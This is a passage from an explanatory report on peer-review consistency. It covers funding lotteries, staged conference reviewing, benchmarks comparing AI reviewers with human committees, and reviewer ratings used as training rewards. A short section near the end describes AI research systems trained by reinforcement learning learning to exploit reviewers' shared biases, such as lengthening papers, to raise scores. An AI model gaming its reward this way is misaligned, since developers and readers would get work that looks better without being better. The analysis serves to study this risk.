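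The two formats handled different applications in different years, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The high correlations also come from votes cast after a discussion, which brings members of one panel into agreement with each other but not with other panels, so the study can't show whether either format makes a second panel more likely to reach the same decision. The better argument for teleconferences is that a funder can spend the money they save on extra reviews.

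### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder supports the clear winners and chooses at random among proposals that reviewers can't rank. This doesn't make decisions more consistent, because a second draw would pick different winners. Supporters argue that choosing between nearly equal scores is already close to random, and that a draw is quicker and less open to bias.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, tested lotteries in a postdoctoral fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020, then extended them to all its schemes, Research Professional News reported. Lotteries have been an option since 2021, according to the SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*.

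Under the SNSF's current process, described in its *Evaluation procedure*, outside reviewers and panel referees first rate each proposal on every criterion and overall. The panel then discusses the proposal, and each member scores it from 1 to 9. The votes stay hidden until everyone has voted, so members can't copy one another's final scores, though the discussion can still sway them.

A statistical model then ranks the proposals. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, explain how it works. Like the NeurIPS model, it separates a proposal's quality from each member's severity and from the remaining noise. It then estimates the probability that each proposal is at least as good as each of the others. The expected rank of proposal *i* is

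expected rank of *i* = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal *k*, of P(*k* is at least as good as *i*)

Suppose that A is better than B with a probability of 90% and better than C with a probability of 95%, while B is better than C with a probability of 55%. The expected ranks are then

- A: 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15
- B: 1 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 2.35
- C: 1 + 0.95 + 0.55 = 2.50

A is clearly first, and B and C are almost tied. If the funder can afford only two proposals, it would be hard to justify choosing B over C on the scores alone.

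To decide which proposals count as tied, the model gives each one a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks with an even chance of containing the true rank. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers. Proposals whose intervals overlap the line are candidates for a draw if the budget can't cover all of them. *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* describes a draw in which staff write proposal numbers on paper and put them in opaque capsules.

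Heyard and colleagues applied the method to fellowship applications from February 2020. Three of the five panels would not have needed to draw lots. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. Using the method, it would have funded the top five, rejected the bottom five, and drawn lots among the other four for the last two fellowships. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn lots among four proposals for two fellowships. Chance would therefore have decided 4 of the 32 fellowships across all five panels.

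SNSF uses the draw sparingly. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* puts the share of project applications decided by lot in the first few years at 4.5%. High demand and budget cuts have since forced SNSF to adjust its funding, according to SNSF's *An investment for the economy and society* (2026). The number of draws depends on how many proposals cluster around the funding line, so tighter budgets don't necessarily mean more draws. SNSF can also choose to fund none of a tied group.

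Draws are rare partly because the 50% interval was chosen to keep the lottery groups small. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice, made because lotteries are controversial. Such an interval has only an even chance of containing a proposal's true rank, so the draw leaves out many proposals that are not clearly better or worse than those in it. The model also measures uncertainty only from disagreement within one panel, whose members have all heard the same discussion. A second panel might rank the proposals quite differently, so a lottery that reflected the full uncertainty would probably be considerably larger.

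Some other funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy, hold lotteries among all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes this design because it can fund a weak proposal while rejecting one that is clearly stronger. SNSF largely avoids this problem by funding the clearly strongest proposals first.

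Another objection, which also applies to SNSF, is that lotteries can be sensitive to small changes in scores. In data from ICLR, NeurIPS and SNSF, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) finds that changing one review by one point can change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. In the medicine example, dropping from fifth to sixth place would reduce a proposal's chance from 100% to 50%. This is a good reason to make the probabilities change more gradually, but not to return to a strict cutoff, where dropping one place can reduce the chance from 100% to zero.

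*Funding by lottery*, an online encyclopedia article, summarises broader worries that lotteries could lower the quality of funded research and weaken public trust. SNSF's draws can't lower quality by much if the tied proposals really are similar in quality. Heyard and colleagues report that SNSF had received no reactions from applicants, positive or negative, and that most applicants to a New Zealand scheme accepted random selection.

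Some funders use lotteries mainly for reasons that may be good but don't bear on whether reviewers agree. The Volkswagen Foundation found that drawing lots after review brought more diversity among its grantees, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues link another German funder's use of a lottery before peer review to a higher share of women and lower estimated costs.

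### Where to spend extra reviews

Averaging more reviews reduces level, pattern and occasion noise, though with diminishing returns. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, used simulations to find where a conference's reviewing time does the most good. They estimate that three two-hour reviews of each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours. Their model sets the noise so that two committees of three reviewers correlate at 0.55, as in 2014.

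With three reviews for every paper, the simulated conference accepts 63% of the papers that truly belong in the top quarter. With eight reviews, a paper that truly ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% would have a 90% chance of acceptance instead of 74%. But the conference would need nearly three times as many reviewing hours, and would spend most of the extra time on papers whose outcome wouldn't change.

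Arbuzov and colleagues propose reviewing in stages. Out of every 1,000 submissions, an AI check would turn back 200 that are badly written or contain basic errors. People who had submitted other papers would then rank short summaries of the remaining 800, ten at a time, spending about six minutes on each summary, until 20 people had ranked each paper. The 300 highest-ranked papers would receive three full reviews each, and the conference would accept 245. Ranking also eliminates level noise, the differences in how harshly reviewers score, because a harsh reader and a lenient one can put the same papers in the same order.

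| Simulated design | Expert hours per submission | Share of the true top quarter accepted | If authors' judgments are twice as noisy | If summary sorts are three times as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three full reviews for every paper | 6 | 63% | – | – |
| About fifteen full reviews for every paper | 30 | 81% | – | – |
| Recommended staged design | 3.4 | 81% | 75% | 71% |
| Cheapest staged design that matches three reviews | 2 | 63% | 56% | 52% |

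The simulation supports using quick judgments to narrow the field and saving full reviews for the papers that remain. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the main results assume that six minutes with a summary is as informative as a two-hour review, which gives the staged design a large advantage when each paper gets 20 such judgments. In the last two columns of the table, the recommended design still does better than three full reviews when the judgments are much noisier, as long as the readers' errors are mostly independent.

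But people who read the same summary may well make the same errors. If a summary hides a weak experiment, all 20 readers will miss it. If such shared errors varied as much as the papers' true quality, the ranking by summaries would correlate with quality at only 0.71 even with unlimited readers, slightly below the 0.74 for three full reviews. Full reviews of the finalists could catch some bad papers, but couldn't bring back good ones already eliminated. When Arbuzov and colleagues tested errors shared by all human readers of a paper, a repeat of the staged process accepted 57% of the same papers, down from 73% and only a little above the 51% for three full reviews.

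The ALMA observatory already uses a similar system, in which applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of more than 8,000 proposals in which these rankings showed the same general trends as those of expert panels, and varied about as much as panel members' scores before discussion. ALMA began hiding names at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the new ranking system. The study supports the idea that applicants can rank short proposals, but doesn't show that a summary can adequately replace a full paper.

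The staged design would also deprive most rejected authors of written reviews. About half of the simulated improvement in choosing the very best papers comes from a much simpler change, having area chairs choose spotlights and orals by average review score. With that change alone, a paper in the true top 0.5% would receive one of these distinctions 66% of the time, compared with 37% now. However, the model treats everything else that chairs consider as noise, so organizers who want talks that interest a broad audience might reasonably accept less consistency.

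## Tests of AI reviewers against human agreement

Developers of AI reviewers have started to use the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as a benchmark, comparing how well an AI system predicts a committee's verdicts with how well a second committee of experts does. Equal accuracy does not establish that the system matches human reviewers, because two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. A second committee also predicts the verdicts only moderately well, and is far from the best possible predictor.

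### The second committee as a benchmark

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. To grade these papers, they built an Automated Reviewer from o4-mini, an OpenAI language model. It reviews a paper five times under the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines the reviews as an area chair would and decides whether to accept the paper.

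Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on two sets of ICLR papers. One had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions might have been in o4-mini's training data. The other was from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Tossing a coin or rejecting every paper gives 0.5. The Automated Reviewer reached 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the newer ones. They give 0.66 for one NeurIPS committee predicting the other's decisions.

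The human figure comes from the 764 duplicated papers that authors didn't withdraw. The original committee accepted 206 of these, and the second committee accepted 99 of the 206, or 48.1%. The original committee rejected 558, and the second rejected 462 of those, or 82.8%. So

balanced accuracy = (0.481 + 0.828) / 2 = 0.654

This rounds to 0.65. Swapping the two committees' roles gives 0.66, and the random subsampling that Yamada and colleagues used to balance accepted and rejected papers may also give 0.66, but the difference is too small to matter.

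The errors behind these similar totals are almost mirror images.

| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Plain accuracy of rejecting everything | 73% | 65% | 56% |

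The Automated Reviewer is much more lenient than a human committee. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 papers. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 600, of which the conference accepted 35%. A second human committee would accept about 250, of which the conference accepted 48%. The Automated Reviewer is therefore worse than a human committee for filtering a large number of AI-written papers, even though their balanced accuracy is equal.

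However, leniency is fairly easy to change. In a smaller test on older papers, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject when uncertain. It then accepted 18% of the rejected papers and rejected 41% of the accepted ones, which is close to the human pattern. They kept the original prompt because the change did not clearly improve the overall results.

They also report that the Automated Reviewer beats the human committee on the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. It scored 0.67 on the 2025 set, compared with 0.49 for the humans. But F1 rises with the share of papers that the conference accepted, which was 44% in the 2025 set and 27% at NeurIPS. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61, so the comparison is a poor measure of judgment. Kappa is a better measure. The error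 rates above give the Automated Reviewer a kappa of about 0.33 on the older papers and 0.30 on the newer ones, compared with 0.31 for the NeurIPS committees.

Overall agreement seems similar, but the humans and the AI judged different papers at different conferences. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no better comparison was available, since ICLR hasn't run a duplicate-committee experiment and NeurIPS doesn't publish all its rejections. The human benchmark is a whole committee, with several reviewers and an area chair, so matching it is a greater achievement than matching one reviewer.

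### How accurate a perfect predictor could be

No predictor can always be right about a committee's verdict, because the verdict depends partly on who happens to be on the committee. The rate at which committees disagree limits any predictor's accuracy, and this limit is easy to calculate.

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly drawn committee would accept a particular paper. The best possible predictor has the value of *p* for every paper and always picks the more likely verdict. It is wrong with probability *e*, the smaller of *p* and 1−*p*. Two independent committees disagree about the paper with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which equals 2*e*(1−*e*). The disagreement rate *d* is the average of this probability over all papers.

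Since *e* is never more than one half, 2(1−*e*) is at least 1, so 2*e*(1−*e*) is at least *e*. The predictor's average error therefore can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* if *e* is either 0 or one half for every paper.

In the other direction, for any given average error, the committees disagree most when *e* is the same for every paper. The average error *ē* must therefore satisfy *d* ≤ 2*ē*(1−*ē*), and solving for *ē* gives the full range:

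(1 − √(1−2*d*)) / 2 ≤ *ē* ≤ *d*

In 2021, the second committee disagreed with the first 23% of the time, so it predicted the first committee's decisions with 77% accuracy. At that disagreement rate, the best possible predictor would be right about 77% to 87% of the time.

The ceiling's position within this range depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the papers. In Price's first model, half the papers are certain to be rejected and the rest are decided by coin toss, so a perfect predictor would do no better than a second committee. If scores follow bell curves, with the correlation of 0.586 measured in 2021, the ceiling is about 84%. The bell curve model is probably more accurate, because committees at ESA agreed somewhat on how to rank the better papers too.

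Plain accuracy is still a poor target, since rejecting all 882 papers would also have been right 77% of the time. Under the same bell-curve model, the highest possible balanced accuracy is roughly 0.76 to 0.79, depending on whether the correlation between committees comes from their decisions or their scores, well above the second committee's 0.65. An AI reviewer could therefore predict a committee's verdict considerably better than another committee does, by making fewer random errors. It would have learned what the typical committee prefers, including any bias that committees share.

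Accuracy well above the ceiling is also a warning sign. If a system is reported to predict decisions as noisy as those at NeurIPS with 95% accuracy, it probably had access to the outcomes.

### Newer models and steadier scores

Newer models appear to have reached the level of a second committee. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested AIPR, a commercial reviewing tool, on submissions to ICLR 2026, which released its decisions after the language model's knowledge cutoff. AIPR scores a paper out of 100 using a long rubric and then checks its own comments against the text. Running on GPT-5.4, it separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.87 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.93) in a sample of 100. Under the bell-curve model, a second NeurIPS committee's average scores would have an AUC of about 0.78, and a perfect predictor would have an AUC of about 0.87.

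AIPR is an imperfect predictor, and the choice of papers raised its AUC. In the main sample of 300 papers, from which the 100 came, a third of the accepted papers were orals, a far larger share than at the conference itself. Orals are easier to tell apart from rejected papers than other accepted papers are.

Some of the "human" ratings may also have come from AI, so an AI reviewer's agreement with them may partly be agreement with other AI reviewers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules.

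Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 the same papers with a single paragraph of instructions and no rubric, which produced an AUC of 0.80. The gap of 0.07 between this and AIPR could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The difference in consistency was much clearer. When Georgantas scored ten papers repeatedly, the typical standard deviation of a paper's scores was 0.7 points with AIPR and 2.8 points with the short prompt.

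Georgantas, who founded and runs AIPR, concludes that AI reviewers lack reliability and that careful engineering can supply it. But part of the improvement may just come from AIPR's narrow range of scores, which are bunched so closely that a cutoff of 60 would have accepted almost every paper. A narrower range makes scores vary less between runs, even if the tool ranks the papers no more consistently. A fairer test would compare the variation between runs with the variation between papers, as the intraclass correlation does for human reviewers.

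AIPR's scores were most convincing for weak papers. ICLR had rejected all 15 of the papers AIPR scored lowest, compared with half of the full sample. Rejected papers that AIPR scored highly often had a contribution that reviewers considered too small, or a flaw that only rerunning an experiment or reworking a proof would expose.

### When an AI committee agrees with itself

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, imitated the duplicate-committee design using only AI judges. Meta's APRES system revises papers to make them clearer and more likely to be cited. It first searches for a list of review questions (more than 60 in one case) whose answers predict citations. For the consistency test, a language model reviewed the papers using these questions and then compared them in pairs, up to 20,000 times. A chess-style rating formula ranked the papers from these comparisons, and the top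 25% counted as accepted.

Zhao and colleagues ran each of four models twice and also compared the models with one another. Two runs of the same model disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS. Disagreement was also fairly low between models from the same company, but it was higher between models from different companies, in some cases higher than if both had chosen papers at random.

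Low disagreement between runs shows that the procedure is stable, but not that it picks good papers, because both runs use the same model and questions and so have the same fixed preferences. At NeurIPS, the second committee consisted of different people. The APRES rerun is equivalent to asking the same human reviewers to score the same proposal again, as Schmaling and Gallo did.

Suppose that half the variation in a model's ratings reflected merit and the other half a fixed bias toward long papers. If a conference used the model to select the top fifth of submissions, 43% of its choices would be wrong, the same share as for the funder whose review scores had a reliability of 0.50. The model would make the same choices every time, so running it repeatedly would not correct any of these mistakes.

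Comparing different models is a better test because they are less likely to share every preference. If two models disagree on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected by chance here, each accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers the other accepts. This shouldn't happen if both track merit and their errors are independent, so at least one must be choosing papers largely for reasons other than merit. Such disagreement is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' other finding that papers with higher AI ratings were much more likely to have been accepted by the conferences. Perhaps that finding held for only some of the models.

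The main evidence that the APRES questions are valid is that they predict citations better than human scores do. The best versions missed a paper's count of influential citations by 1.9 to 2.0 on average, compared with about 5 for predictions from human scores. But the papers averaged only 2.07 such citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every one would also have given an average error of about 2.07. APRES would then have barely improved on that guess, which makes its advantage over human scores much less impressive.

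### Finding errors and judging importance

Scores and verdicts don't show whether a reviewer's criticisms are any good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists marked each criticism as correct or incorrect. They rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels, then judged whether the evidence was sufficient for those with at least some significance.

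A second scientist independently judged the criticisms of 27 papers, so the study also measured how well experts agree about reviews.

| Judgment | Same answer | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |

Experts seem to agree far better on correctness than on significance, but kappa is almost the same for both. This is because the scientists considered nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, which makes chance agreement high. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because kappa can be very low when almost all the answers are the same. AC1 corrects for much less chance agreement in such cases, and is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

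Both statistics describe the same answers, and which one to use depends on the question. Two experts usually agree that a sound criticism is sound, but they agree much less about which criticisms are wrong. The figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Experts can therefore find it hard to settle even factual questions about a paper, at least when they work alone.

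By these judgments, the AI reviewers made more mistakes than each paper's top-rated human reviewer but raised more significant points. The scientists considered 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human and 79% for the lowest-rated. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human. The other two models were about level with the top-rated human on this measure.

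The format probably favoured the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to choose their strongest. Human reviewers made about nine on average and often included minor ones. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, since the survey asked them to compare each AI reviewer with the humans.

Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI, but in only 3% when both were human. Three AI reviewers together raised fewer than half of the points that human reviewers had made. Adding a second and third AI reviewer therefore brings less new information than adding humans would, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes independent errors, would overstate the benefit. The small overlap between human reviewers' criticisms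 also helps explain why their scores agree so poorly.

The largest trial of AI reviews at a real conference found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar each. They contained no scores or recommendations.

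In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and gave too much weight to minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance.

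In a voluntary survey, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because they resented the human reviewers, who also scored their papers. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Every paper received an AI review, so the trial can't show whether the reviews made decisions better or more consistent.

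Biswas and colleagues also used AI to insert 783 flaws into published papers and checked how many their system caught. It found 76% of the flaws in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which Jayaram and colleagues describe, looks for errors and possible improvements instead of giving subjective ratings. It was tested on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in their proofs or equations. It found 26 of the errors, compared with 16 for a single request to the same underlying model. One of the tool's developers is Corinna Cortes, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment.

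Both tests measured how many known errors a system found, but not how many false alarms it raised. False alarms seem to be common. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had used earlier versions of the tool before submitting to two conferences. Only 56% at one and 65% at the other described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual, though more than 90% found it helpful. An area chair who doesn't know a proof may be unable to dismiss a mistaken objection to it as quickly as its author can.

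Better error-checking would probably do little to help committees agree, since very few of the disputes at NeurIPS 2021 involved a possible fatal flaw. Its main benefit would be catching errors that both committees miss, which no consistency experiment can detect.

### Grant proposals

Evidence on grants is scarcer because funders keep most applications confidential. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 fellowship applications submitted to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, which Sweden's public records laws made available. Several medium-sized language models scored the applications on the research question, the method and the applicant's competence, and the paper compared their scores with the original expert scores.

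The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with one another. Google's Gemma 3 27b had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.33, which is 56% of the correlation between the experts. The experts' correlation with one another was therefore about 0.59, so noise in their scores can't be the main reason the models did so much worse. The 0.33 is probably a little too high, since it is the best of many results from a small sample.

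Sandström and Thelwall put the models at a disadvantage by removing personal information, which made it hard to judge an applicant's competence, and by choosing models that a funder could run on its own computers instead of the most capable ones available. Oddly, Gemma did best when given only titles and summaries. It may have responded to topics and phrasing that experts tended to like, without assessing the research plans.

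In a well-known 1997 study, Wennerås and Wold used these applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. If the experts' scores were biased, a model that matched them perfectly would have reproduced the bias. If a model's scores differed from the experts', they could be worse or fairer, and the correlation alone can't show which.

At least one funder already uses AI scores. The La Caixa foundation in Spain uses language models to flag the weakest proposals, which two experts then read quickly. It rejects a flagged proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. According to Sandström and Thelwall, this has reduced the number of reviews only slightly.

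### One acceptance at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

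The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. Three papers are also too few to tell much about how good the AI Scientist's papers usually are. If each had a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one would still get in 49% of the time. If they were as good as the average submission, with a 70% chance each, two or more would be rejected 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is compatible with any acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%.

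The papers weren't typical of the system's output either. Yamada and colleagues chose the most promising ideas and experiments, then picked the three papers from 37 finished drafts. They checked that the code worked and the formatting was correct, but did not edit the text. They point out that the AI Scientist would have produced the same papers without this selection. The result shows that an AI system could write a paper that passed review at this level, but not how often it would do so unaided.

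Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the three papers themselves, and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The Automated Reviewer initially rated all three below the conference standard. After the team adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it favoured the paper that the human reviewers had preferred, though a random pick would have had a one-in-three chance of matching them.

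The paper compares its experiment with only two others, involving the systems Carl and Zochi, and people contributed more to the manuscripts in both. For Carl, people wrote the related-work sections and edited other parts. For Zochi, people steered the experiments and made the figures.

A more informative test would need many more papers and no human selection. If a workshop accepts 70% of its submissions, researchers would have to submit more than 40 AI-written papers to have a good chance of detecting that the true acceptance rate for such papers is 50%. Sending each paper to two independent committees would also show whether reviewers agree as much about AI-written papers as about papers by people.

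## Reviewer judgments as a training signal for AI research systems

Developers can use expert judgments to train AI systems as well as to test them. For example, if an AI reviewer scores every paper an AI scientist writes, the developer can train the AI scientist to write papers that score higher. The system then learns whatever raises the scores, including any mistakes the reviewers make consistently.

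### From comparisons to rewards

Training data often consist of comparisons, because one reviewer's 6 may be another's 7. An expert looks at two items, such as two research ideas, and picks the better one or gives it a higher rating. The Bradley–Terry formula converts many such choices into a score *r* for each item. It assumes that an expert's chance of preferring item A to item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

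P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% with a 1-point lead, and 88% with a 2-point lead.

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. Developers adjust it until the probabilities from the formula match the experts' choices as closely as possible. It can then score items that no expert has seen. Developers can have a research system produce many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

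### A reward model trained on scientists' ratings

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected an unusually large set of expert judgments for this purpose. They invited 112,101 scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses written by language models. The models had read a summary of the puzzle that the scientist's own paper addressed, but not the paper's answer. Each scientist received five hypotheses, rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

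Bao and colleagues paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist, then trained a reward model on the pairs with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that accounts for the size of the preference. The model has to score two hypotheses rated 8 and 3 further apart than two rated 6 and 5. They used only four pairs per scientist. When they added pairs whose order followed from the others, the model memorised its training data, ranking nearly 90% of the training pairs correctly but fewer than 60% of new ones.

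The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, across 5,000 new pairs without ties. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Three leading general reward models | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |
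| Three AI judges, scoring each idea separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| The same AI judges, comparing the two ideas | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |

Training on scientists' ratings clearly helped, but a comparison with the middle rows overstates the gain. The AI judges fell below 50% because they often gave both ideas the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. When Bao and colleagues asked them directly which idea was better, the best judge came within 3 to 8 percentage points of the trained models, although the answers changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question. The judges were 2025 models, so current ones might do better. In chemistry and medicine, where there were fewer ratings, the specialised models were less consistent, and the chemistry model got only 48% of feasibility pairs right.

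The reward model's input also included the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists tended to rate ideas similar to their own as more likely to be true but less novel, so the model may have succeeded partly by measuring this similarity. None of the simpler novelty measures that Bao and colleagues tested used this similarity, so it is hard to know how much of the model's accuracy reflects scientific judgment.

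### Comparison with agreement between reviewers

For comparison, Bao and colleagues estimated how often human reviewers agree about which of two papers is better. They used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and workshops, and paired up papers from the same conference. When one reviewer of paper A gave a higher score than one reviewer of paper B, another reviewer of A also gave a higher score than another reviewer of B 61% of the time. They conclude that their reward models exceed this human benchmark.

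The tasks are too different to support that conclusion. The reviewers judged full papers, many of them in computer science, while the model judged short hypotheses in other fields. The model also had information about the scientist whose choice it was predicting, which a second reviewer doesn't have. Most importantly, the survey asked each scientist to rate ideas about their own paper and did not measure how often two scientists would agree about the same ideas.

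The same scientist also rated both hypotheses in a pair, so a harsh scientist was harsh about both, whereas the 61% combines scores from four reviewers who may differ in severity. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers human agreement, but the effect is probably small. If scores follow bell curves, 61% agreement on pairs corresponds to a single-review reliability of about 0.34, close to many of the estimates from journals and funders. Removing differences in severity as large as those at NeurIPS 2014 would raise the agreement only to about 62%.

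Even on the same task, a model could agree with a reviewer more than 61% of the time just by making fewer random errors than a second reviewer would. At a reliability of 0.34, a model that perfectly predicted the average score reviewers would give each paper would match one reviewer's ranking of two papers about 70% of the time.

### Independent errors and shared bias

Random disagreement between experts is manageable in training. If each reviewer picks the better of two papers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 25 reviewers is right about 98% of the time. Developers rarely have 25 opinions on the same pair, but a reward model can pool opinions on many similar papers. With enough data, it gives the better paper a higher score, though a 70% preference corresponds to a lead of only 0.85 points. A reward model can therefore be more consistent than any of the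 reviewers whose judgments it was trained on.

A model trained on reviewer judgments learns the typical reviewer's preference. If most reviewers care about experiments and a minority care about theory, the model will mostly favour good experiments, and the minority's view will have little influence on what the research system produces. A conference with the same reviewers would still accept some theoretical papers that happened to be assigned to reviewers who care about theory.

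Averaging more reviews doesn't remove a bias that reviewers share. If nearly all reviewers overrate long papers, more data will only make the model reproduce that bias more precisely. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse because it favours any change that raises the score, and making a paper longer is much easier than making it better, so the research system can learn to exploit the bias without any intention to deceive.

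Clear, confident writing is a plausible example. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that it made NeurIPS reviewers more confident. Clarity is a merit in itself, and in papers written by people it may also be a sign of careful work. But a language model can write fluently about a badly designed experiment, so fluency is a much weaker sign of careful work in AI-written papers.

The survey by Bao and colleagues suggests two other examples. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after the analysis accounted for their ratings of each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability. Some of these preferences would cancel out in a reward model that pooled many scientists' ratings, but popular approaches have more supporters, so the model would probably still favour them. An increase in an idea's perceived probability also raised willingness to adopt it about two and a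 half times as much as an equal increase in perceived novelty. That may be sensible for a laboratory that can run only one experiment, but a system trained on such ratings would learn to propose safe ideas to everyone.

Biased training data can have a similar effect even when no reviewers are involved. All the language models in the survey proposed null hypotheses (predictions of no effect or relationship) less often than scientists did. Bao and colleagues think this is because researchers rarely publish null results. If reviewers also prefer positive findings, a reward model trained on their choices would reinforce the tendency.

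Replacing human judges with AI ones introduces other biases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) tested how well eight language models judged whether the sources cited in a long report supported its claims. The models' F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable, but some models were much more lenient than others. A research system trained with a lenient judge could learn that weak citations are good enough, while one trained with a strict judge might learn to avoid claims that need a citation. Developers who compared the judges only by F1 score would miss the difference in leniency.

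### Choosing the best of 100 outputs

The harm from both kinds of error is easiest to see when a developer selects one output from many. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers whose quality follows a bell curve, and the developer keeps the paper with the highest review score. With a perfect reviewer, the developer would keep the best paper, which is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.

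With noisy reviews, the highest *score* is still about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, but part of that lead is luck. The expected lead in quality is 2.5 times the correlation between score and quality. If errors are independent, that correlation is the square root of the score's reliability:

average gain in quality = 2.5 × √reliability

| How the developer chooses | Reliability | Gain in standard deviations | Share of papers worse than this |
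|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 2.5 | 99% |
| Mean of four reviews | 0.57 | 1.9 | 97% |
| One review | 0.25 | 1.25 | 89% |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Selecting papers by even a single unreliable review achieves half of the possible gain, so reviews are worth using for selection. But developers shouldn't take the winning score at face value, because with one review per paper, about three-quarters of the winner's lead in score comes from a generous reviewer and only a quarter from quality.

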